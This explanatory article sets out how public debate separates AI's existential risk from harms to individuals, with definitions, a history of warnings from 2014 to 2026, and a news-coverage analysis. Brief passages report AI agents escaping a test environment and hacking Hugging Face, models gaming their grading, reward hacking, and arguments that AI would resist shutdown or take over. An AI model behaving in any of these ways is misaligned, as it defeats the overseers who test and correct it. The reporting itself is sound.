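# How public debate describes AI's risk to humanity and its harms to individuals

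## What separates a risk to humanity from a harm to a person?

Public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) covers two kinds of danger. One is a risk to humanity, in which AI systems, or people who misuse them, might kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to control its own future. The other is harm to particular people and communities, such as a wrongful arrest after a face-recognition error, a sexual image that a classmate made with an app, or a job lost to software. No AI disaster has yet happened on the scale of humanity, while courts, schools and employers already deal with the everyday harms. Scientists, executives, campaigners and politicians disagree about which danger deserves more attention. Much of this disagreement comes from ambiguous terms, because "existential", "catastrophic", "long-term" and "present" each have several meanings and people on both sides switch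 between them.

### Harm and risk

Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, complain that writers on security, ethics and AI use the word "harm" widely but rarely define it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), a study of real incidents, defines harm as "an outcome negatively affecting people and their interests". *AI Harmonics* (2025) also includes harm to organisations, society and the environment. The broader definition matters because large amounts of fabricated evidence can damage a court system even when nobody can identify a person it hurt.

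A risk combines a possible harm with its probability. *AI Harmonics* multiplies the chance that a system fails, or that someone exploits it, by the expected impact. By that formula, a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming a million people equals the certainty of harming a thousand, because the average number of people harmed is the same. Whether anyone *should* treat the two as equal is a separate moral question.

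A single incident can also involve both harm and risk. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) has its annotators mark a harm as "actual" if public reports state that it occurred, and as "potential" if they suggest that it is reasonably likely. If medical records leak, the loss of privacy is an actual harm and blackmail is a potential one. Khan and Prithula add that severity depends on how long a harm lasts and whether anyone can undo it. A bank can correct a wrongly refused loan within a week. Definitions of a risk to humanity depend mostly on whether anyone can undo the damage.

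### Catastrophic, extinction and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass death, from which humanity could recover. The threshold for "very large" is a matter of convention. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reports two thresholds in *Extinction of the human species*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses a tenth of the world's population. The influenza of 1918 killed between 17 and 100 million people, 1–5% of everyone alive, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the Black Death may have reached a tenth in *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book of the same name.

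An extinction risk is a risk that all humans die, and "existential" usually has this meaning in news reports. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the concern is *premature* extinction. It also would not be a disaster if humans slowly evolved into another species with equal intelligence and an equal capacity for well-being.

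Greaves then argues that defining a risk to humanity as a risk of extinction is too narrow, however carefully the definition is worded. A nuclear war might reduce the survivors to subsistence, with advanced civilisation never returning. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the whole world. People would survive in both cases, but most of what the future could have held would be lost.

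Existential risk is the wider concept that includes these cases. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, first defined it as a risk that, if it happened, would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom's 2013 definition specifies that the extinction must be premature and the potential must be for *desirable* future development. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*), and an existential risk as one that threatens such destruction. The book sorts these catastrophes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and a dystopia without escape. "Humanity" here includes any new moral agents that humans might give rise to.

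Calling a dystopia "existential" is a little awkward, since nothing obviously stops existing. Greaves has some sympathy with that complaint, but offers the reply that a flourishing future stops existing. Greaves keeps the word mainly because it is the standard term.

A harder problem is that nobody can observe whether a loss is permanent. Suppose an AI-assisted dictatorship took over the world tomorrow. If an existential catastrophe has to actually destroy most of the future's value, no one could be certain that one had happened, because the regime might fall in fifty years. If it only has to destroy most of the value people could reasonably expect, the takeover would count once the evidence pointed to a lasting regime. Greaves leans towards the second kind of definition.

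Whether something counts as a risk also depends on the evidence available at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people who ran it could not rule that outcome out. By the same reasoning, calling AI an existential risk is a claim about what people can rule out today, so humanity's later survival would not show that the claim was wrong.

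### Where humanity and the person come apart

The definitions distinguish harm to humanity from the total harm done to individuals. Ord imagines that everyone alive lives out a natural life and dies painlessly, with nobody to follow. That would be an existential catastrophe with no victim among the living, though Ord thinks almost any realistic version would be terrible for them. In Bostrom's contrasting example, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would destroy many individuals and whole persecuted peoples, but it would be "endurable" for humanity, which could eventually recover.

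Bostrom says outright that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. But in the same paper he describes the worst disasters of the past, including the world wars, as "mere ripples" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole. A reader who thinks first of the people in those disasters might understandably take offence.

The terms come from a 2002 grid in which Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Later versions of the grid add a column for imperceptible harms and a row for harms that reach all later generations, and Bostrom's 2013 version replaces "terminal" with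 "crushing". The grid has no axis for probability, so an event's place in it doesn't indicate how likely the event is.

A deepfake is a fabricated image, video or recording of a real person, and loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems.

| Event | Scope | Severity | What would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring decision | Personal | Endurable | Many employers use the same software, which widens the scope |
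| A sexual deepfake of one student | Personal | Endurable or crushing | Whether the student's life recovers |
| An election swayed by fakes | Local | Endurable | The winner abolishes elections, which makes it crushing |
| An AI-assisted pandemic | Global | Endurable | Nobody survives, or civilisation never recovers |
| Permanent loss of control | All generations | Crushing | People regain control after all |

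The severity column is unreliable because its ratings depend on who is harmed. A pandemic is crushing for each person it kills but endurable for humanity as a whole. Permanent loss of control belongs in the existential box even if it kills no one, so an existential risk is not necessarily an extinction risk. *A New Typology of Risks*, an essay from the emerging-technology think tank IEET, identifies a flaw in the scope column, where "personal", "local" and "global" measure spread in space but "generations" measures spread in time. A false criminal record that holds back one family for three generations is small in space but long in time, so it has no obvious square.

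### What "present versus future" runs together

Few people outside philosophy use the grid. Journalists and campaigners talk about present harms and future risks, or near-term and long-term ones. That pair of words bundles four separate contrasts:

- whether the damage falls on one person or on everyone
- whether it falls now or later
- whether the evidence for it is solid or speculative
- whether a person does the damage with an AI system, or the system does it in pursuit of a goal of its own

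Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, break the phrase down in a similar way, but they ask how advanced the AI system is rather than whether the agent is human or machine. The question of agency comes from Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), who describe two routes to extinction in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In the first, people cause it by accident or misuse, for instance when a small group builds a biological weapon with a language model's help. The second is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend.

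Many cases combine the four contrasts differently from the stereotypes, in which a present harm is well documented and done to one person by a company or an abuser, while a future risk is speculative and threatens everyone through a rogue machine. Someone will almost certainly make a sexual deepfake of a child who is now ten years old, which is a future harm done by one person to another. In 2022, researchers showed that an AI system designed to find medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them possibly deadlier than any known agent. They demonstrated this ability in an existing system and it hurt nobody, but it is relevant to the risk of mass death. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could make inequality irreversible, a long-term effect of near-term technology. Some writers go further and describe an accumulative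 existential risk, in which many smaller harms interact and weaken society until it cannot recover.

People who miss these differences argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's case for existential risk with survey data in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it would come soon. Etzioni had answered a claim about severity with evidence about timing. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the real disagreement as one over how important and feasible it is to work on the problem today.

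The term "long-term" has also become outdated because forecasts have shortened. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, notes that until about 2021 forecasters mostly placed transformative AI decades away, and that many had since cut this to single-digit years. Häggström proposes dropping the term because calling an event "long-term" only confuses people when leading experts think it may happen within the decade.

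### The same words for different things

Swoboda and colleagues found that both sides of the argument use terms loosely. Their examples from critics of existential-risk talk include Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for work on bias in face recognition. Her book *Unmasking AI* moves between lethal weapons, the deaths of individuals and structural violence without noting the shifts. Another critic, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably and contrasted them with "immediate" and "tangible" risks. People who take existential risk seriously also use these terms loosely. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio treats "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote a long report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential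 risk without defining the term, and Dan Hendrycks and co-authors use both "catastrophic" and "existential" without distinguishing them. Swoboda and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so the examples show that the habit exists in both camps but not how common it is.

One proposed remedy is to use "existential risk" to mean only extinction, because the public argument is mostly about extinction. This would match newspaper usage. But Bostrom's definition has, since 2002, also covered a permanent dictatorship and a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive, and these cases would then need a new name.

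### Frames and agendas

Word choice is part of what media researchers call a frame, a way of presenting an issue that selects some aspects of it and so suggests what the problem is, who caused it and what to do. In the spring of 2023, many leading technologists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A hypothetical front-page headline about it, "Experts warn AI could wipe out humanity", would suggest that the problem is a future technology, that the danger comes from the machine, and that the signatories are the people to consult. That year the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which suggests that the problem is products already on sale and that the warnings may be part of the problem too. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial argued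 that doomsday talk weakens calls for regulation and lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the discussion. This is a version of the distraction argument, the claim that talk of existential risk takes attention, money or regulation away from present harms.

Agenda-setting is the influence media have over which issues people and governments treat as important. If every newspaper ran stories about the risk of human extinction from AI for a month, readers might come to rank it as a pressing issue even if half of them thought the experts warning about it were wrong.

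### Two research communities

The two vocabularies belong, roughly, to two groups of researchers. AI safety centres on severe risks from advanced systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field from Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky to a later technical agenda on problems such as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. AI ethics centres on present harms and draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. To explain the biased hiring decision, a safety researcher would tend to suspect that the engineers gave the software the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher would tend to look at the unequal history in its data and at whose interests the objective served.

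AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work apart. Across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The fields may be less separate than that figure suggests, because about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used key terms from both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score how far 3,536 papers engaged with the other field, and it rated 95.4% of them "disengaged". They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, which seems too strong, since their measure counts a paper on the inner workings of neural networks as disengaged if it never mentions ethics. Only about 1.5% of ethics papers and 0.3% of safety papers rejected the other field's outlook outright. Both fields study opaque systems, unreliable tests, weak governance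 and malicious use, including deepfakes used to impersonate people.

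## How did human extinction enter public debate about AI?

Warnings that AI could end humanity have reached the general public in waves since 2014, and each time someone has responded on behalf of people AI systems were already hurting. These responses have become faster. The first prominent one took about two years, responses to the 2023 warnings took days or weeks, and the first rebuttals of September 2026 came out while the post that prompted them was still spreading.

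### 2014 to 2016: superintelligence and a "blind spot"

In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that far outperform people at almost everything. He argued that nearly any goal gives a capable machine reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, so a system with a carelessly chosen goal might destroy humanity without malice. The entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Musk then gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, for research on keeping AI beneficial.

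A common objection at the time was that any risk of extinction from AI was far off. Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of technology, and the law professor Ryan Calo argued instead that fears about the future were distracting researchers from systems already in use in courtrooms and hospitals. Their article, *There is a blind spot in AI research*, appeared in *Nature* in October 2016, years before most newspaper readers met this distraction argument. One of its examples was a score that US judges used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that the score wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to study how such systems affect everyone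 involved, from design through to regulation.

### 2023: a pause letter, a resignation and one sentence

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no major developer paused. Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter. The signatories asked whether machines should flood people with propaganda and take over their jobs, and whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Headlines focused on the question about civilisation.

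The letter cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots" to support its claim that advanced AI posed profound risks. "Stochastic Parrots" had instead argued that large language models string words together by probability without understanding them, absorb prejudice from their training text and use a great deal of energy. On 31 March Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written the paper, published a reply. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking machine-made images and text, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. The harms they listed were the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They insisted that people and companies cause these harms, so a story about powerful "digital minds" hides who is responsible.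 Mitchell told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Others thought the letter far too mild. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* on 29 March that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt, with governments willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce it.

Early in May Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He told the *New York Times* that his more immediate worries included fake pictures and text becoming so common that people could no longer tell what was true. A CNN interviewer then asked why he had not backed Gebru, who had lost her job at Google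 in a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. Hinton answered that the concerns of such critics were not as "existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who runs the messaging service Signal, told *Fast Company* it was stunning to suggest that harms to black people, women, disabled people and insecure workers were not existential. Hinton was right by Bostrom's definition, since those harms do not threaten humanity's whole future. But that definition does not answer Whittaker's objection, which was that in ordinary speech, saying these harms are not existential ranks them as less serious.

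The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, followed with the one-sentence statement on 30 May. The statement placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of companies building the technology: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement was short enough that people who disagreed on other questions could sign it, but that also meant it gave no mechanism, date or probability. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said the same day that societies could deal with bias, misinformation and extinction together. Whittaker called the extinction story a "ghost story" that hijacked attention from the problems regulation needed to solve.

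Four weeks later, *Nature*'s editors sided with the critics in an editorial against "doomsday" talk. They concluded that existential-risk narratives "are not constructive", while serious discussion of actual risks is. The philosopher Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, singled out this editorial because of the journal's influence. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA managers told investigators that they aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, but their own engineers put the real figure nearer one in 100. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price treats that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. On this view, *Nature*'s editors would have needed near-certainty to dismiss the warnings, and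 they had not gathered the expertise that could provide it.

Price's reply works against critics who dismiss the risk of extinction. It does much less against the complaint that harms to individuals are neglected, because a low bar for taking extinction seriously doesn't settle how much attention a wrongly flagged defendant should get. Price accepts this and wants regulators to deal with both extinction risk and individual harms. Critics also worry that sufficiently terrible stories could justify stopping almost anything. Price responds that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, but those figures come largely from the experts whose judgement the critics were questioning.

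### Bletchley and the retreat from safety language

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, brought the warnings into international diplomacy. He had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in May, and on 1 and 2 November 2023 he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Delegations from 28 countries, including the United States and China, and from the European Union signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Three of the four roundtables on risk covered matters such as misuse and loss of control, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other national and international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation.

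More than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals had written to Sunak beforehand to say that the summit marginalised the workers and communities AI affected most. The best-known reply came from the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, in a speech in London on the summit's first day. Harris accepted that AI-made bioweapons and cyberattacks could endanger humanity, then asked whether AI's harms were not also existential for an older man thrown off his health plan by a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfakes, and a father in prison because of a biased face-recognition match. Like Whittaker, Harris borrowed "existential", the other side's strongest word, and she used it to widen "AI safety" to cover both kinds of harm.

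By early 2025, governments were dropping the word "safety". Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office that January. In February his vice-president, JD Vance, told the next major AI summit, in Paris, that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same week.

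People worried about present harms did not gain from this. *Wired* reported in March that the US government had removed the phrases "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its new instructions to outside scientists. The British institute kept severe risks in its remit but announced that it would no longer focus on bias. Washington thus dropped terms for both concerns at once, which is evidence against the view that they compete for a fixed amount of official attention.

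Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to revive the extinction warning in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers train AI systems rather than design them part by part, so nobody can choose what goals a system ends up with. They warn that a superhuman system with slightly alien goals would use the world's resources for itself, and they call for an international ban. The book became a bestseller, though reviewers such as the science writer Adam Becker, in *The Atlantic*, found no evidence-based case in it. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna had already responded to extinction warnings of this kind in *The AI Con*, published that May, where they treat predictions of doom and promises of abundance as two versions of the same hype. On the day Yudkowsky and Soares's book was published, 16 September,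 a US Senate subcommittee heard from parents who blamed chatbots for their teenagers' suicides.

### September 2026: Jacob Coxon's thread

Employees of AI companies issued another round of warnings in February 2026. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) said that business and technology circles were obsessed with the subject but that it "hardly registers in the White House and Congress".

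Before September, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading laboratories called for tools to slow automated AI development, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay that favoured a slower pace and binding rules for every company. Two days later OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

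A few hours after Clark's post, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and were "gambling with our lives". In his view, OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but raced anyway because they believed nobody else would be as careful. Most news reports quoted his claim that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

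The opening post had more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026). A copy of the post in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) shows 169 million views five days later. X counts views rather than people, so one person can account for many. The separate post with the sentence about killing everyone had far fewer views, with 24.1 million when *The AI Apocalypse?* (Zeteo, 2026) reproduced it.

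Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on preventing misalignment, replied to that post, and his reply drew 40.2 million views in the same collection. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at the company, added, speaking for himself, that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would not give a probability for "literal extinction" but thought humanity would need luck to avoid the various bad outcomes.

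These posts are good evidence for part of what Coxon claimed, because named AI developers confirmed that they hold the belief he attributed to developers. The posts cannot show whether the belief is true or how common it is, since people who disagreed had less reason to post and Marks's remark about seniority is an impression. The claims also differ slightly, as Coxon gave the end of the decade, Hubinger gave ten years, and Marks included outcomes "similarly bad" to extinction. For comparison, Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%.

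Television covered the story immediately. On Wednesday night, Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that he was more afraid of AI that makes itself more intelligent than of anything current models can do. Hinton told the BBC the same day that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. Coxon also appeared on Fox News and on the liberal channel MS NOW, where he said it could be "lights out" for humanity. In *Ex-Anthropic Researcher’s Apocalyptic Warning That AI May ‘Kill Us All’ Sends Chills*, Gilmour (2026) describes an unusually broad reaction from liberal and conservative commentators, politicians and investors. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. The following Monday, ABC and NBC led their evening news with the dangers of AI. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, written for a conservative media-criticism site,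 Bonilla (2026) accused ABC and NBC of echoing hysterical fears and praised CBS for letting viewers decide.

Journalists had trouble judging the warnings they reported. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in Axios on 9 September that the warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", but that it would be reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models. They also reassured readers that nobody was describing an imminent threat, which seems inconsistent with Marks's statement, quoted in the same article, that extinction could come in the next few years. The Fox News columnist Howard Kurtz was blunter in a piece the radio station WFMD republished as *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026). He argued that if the experts cannot agree, reporters who cover everything from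 politics to war have little idea how serious the threat is, and that the volume of their coverage still creates a sense of crisis.

The reasons this warning spread further than earlier ones are partly guesswork. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, thought people had become newly afraid of an old message. Forlini suggested that the Hugging Face hack had given people a concrete picture of a system out of control, and that anxiety about data centres and jobs had made them more willing to listen. If she is right about the second point, worry about present harms helped the extinction warning spread. Neither journalist had data to test these claims, though pollsters soon began asking people about their fears.

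Critics questioned Coxon's credibility, his evidence and his priorities. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) puts his time at Anthropic at about six weeks or at most a few months. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon himself said he had stayed roughly four months and left two months before he would have received his shares. A short stay weakens his account of how Anthropic works, but it matters less to his claim about what developers believe, which people with longer service confirmed.

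Forlini objected that Coxon offered no documents, named no project that regulators could stop and proposed no law, and that a frightened reader could do nothing with the warning. That seems fair, although Marks did point to specific hacks in his own thread.

On 14 September, after Altman, Amodei and Musk had joined the calls for a slowdown, Lennard (2026) responded on behalf of people already harmed in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She declined to guess whether the executives were sincere or, as many critics suspected, advertising. Either way, she argued, talk of extinction was a convenient distraction from known harms, and it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Her other main example was the use of AI in war. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, argued that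 the press's obsession distracted from a deadlier problem, the collapse of the agencies that are supposed to regulate in the public interest.

The story continued on 24 November, when *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that, according to more than two dozen sources, many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. Because Mills's sources are anonymous, readers cannot judge each source's credibility as they could with the September posts.

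### Presidents, a party journal and Toronto

Two days after the thread, reporters asked Trump whether he had concerns about extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He worried about losing to China, and he put the American lead at about a year. In the same week, members of Congress proposed new rules and the European Commission called for global ones. A Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". On 14 September Trump went further, in an attack that Sorace and Price (2026) covered live in *Trump blasts AI ‘conspiracy’ as Altman, Amodei warn of dangers* and the Associated Press reported under the headline *Trump calls AI risks a "hoax"*.

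By early November Trump's tone had softened. He said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to a Reuters report titled *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He had stopped calling the danger invented, but he still did not want strict rules for it. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

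China's official language on AI risk also grew stronger. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. An essay in a party journal signals what officials may say but is not policy.

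In Toronto the same month, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback and a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre, told an audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In September he had backed Coxon's warning and written of a "meaningful" risk. He attributed the risk to training that rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and said that models are learning to game the grading. At the same event, Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it. *Forbes Australia* covered both talks in *"Sock puppets": the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell*.

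### What recurred, and what was new in 2026

The warnings have often covered more than extinction. The pause letter also mentioned jobs and propaganda, and Hinton talked about fake images. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the right to criticise their companies in public, and listed deeper inequality alongside human extinction among AI's risks. In reply, critics have more often disputed what deserves attention and who gains from the warning than whether the danger is real. This may be why the same exchange keeps happening. Critics can show that a warning is convenient for a company without showing that it is false, and evidence that extinction is possible doesn't address complaints about harms such as biased court scores.

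However, the harms described in the replies have changed. Crawford and Calo wrote about defendants, and Harris asked her audience to picture a patient, a woman and a father. In September 2026 Lennard and Bode wrote mainly about data centres, weapons and failing regulators, where it is harder to identify one injured person.

The heads of the largest AI companies signed a warning about extinction in 2023, but their employees were more guarded. The four people who signed the 2024 letter while working at OpenAI all did so anonymously. In September 2026, by contrast, current staff used their names and job titles, and one of them gave a numerical estimate of the risk.

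The response from heads of government was less new. Sunak had said he was looking carefully at the 2023 statement, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, had read it out to the European Parliament that September. The response changed more in Washington. When a reporter at a White House briefing in March 2023 read out Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die, people in the room laughed and the press secretary joked about the reporter's delivery. In 2026 reporters asked the president about this, and he answered himself and kept returning to the subject for two months.

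## How much news coverage concerns existential risk, and how is it worded?

Warnings of extinction make up a small part of English-language coverage of AI over the long term, although they were prominent in headlines for a few weeks in 2023 and again in 2026. In a count covering 27 countries, about 7% of the articles that mentioned any harm from AI mentioned an existential one. The count stops in October 2024, almost two years before Jacob Coxon's thread, and the 7% depends a good deal on what the researchers chose to count.

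### From 1.2 million links to 16,312 articles

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) searched GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, for 41 terms such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "facial recognition". They collected links to about 1.2 million English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept only national news outlets, to exclude company and technology blogs, and only those whose political leaning the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates, which left 163,314 articles. They could retrieve the text of 42,853, about one in four, because the others had vanished or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages. American outlets published 43% of the retrieved articles.

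The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI, good or bad, and then to write a one-sentence summary of each negative effect. This produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. The model found no negative effects to summarise in the other 62% of the retrieved articles.

The researchers began with a list of risks that another team had drawn from eight government and 16 company policies. The list had no entry for existential risk, so they added one and defined it as the potential extinction of humanity or collapse of human civilisation because of AI. Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 of the summaries by hand and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4o then labelled the whole set. The researchers merged the labels into twelve categories and reported the shares for six.

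| Category | What it includes | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, financial instability, deception, election interference, damage to journalism | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright, crime | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Mental health, over-reliance, loss of human creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes, hate speech, help with making weapons | 8.3% |
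| Existential | Extinction, collapse of civilisation, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use, carbon emissions, mining | 1.9% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one article can mention several risks. The existential share amounts to roughly 1,180 articles, which is under 3% of all the AI articles the researchers retrieved. Existential risk accounts for 3.5% of the individual summaries. All three figures describe the same coverage, so a "share of coverage" is ambiguous unless the denominator is stated.

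Economic risks appeared in about 25% of the articles, and deception and political manipulation in 18.5%. Allaham and colleagues conclude that news media seem more concerned with tangible present risks than with what public figures say about superintelligence. The categories don't quite support that conclusion, because they sort risks by type and not by timing. Many economic stories are about jobs that AI might take in future. One of the researchers' examples of a societal risk is a financial system too complex for anyone to understand or control, which is as speculative as many warnings about extinction.

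Existential risk also looks less neglected when compared with harms to individuals. Content safety, which covers sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, had a share only about one percentage point higher. Allaham and colleagues were surprised that harms so severe for the people affected received so little attention. Of the summaries they labelled by hand, 38 concerned existential risk, 37 discrimination, seven sexual content and two harm to children. This sample is too small to rank close categories reliably, and in the full count discrimination appeared in 13% of articles, well ahead of existential risk. Still, before 2025 an ordinary reader seems to have been at least as likely to see a story about the end of humanity as one about an AI-made sexual image.

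### How far to trust the sorting

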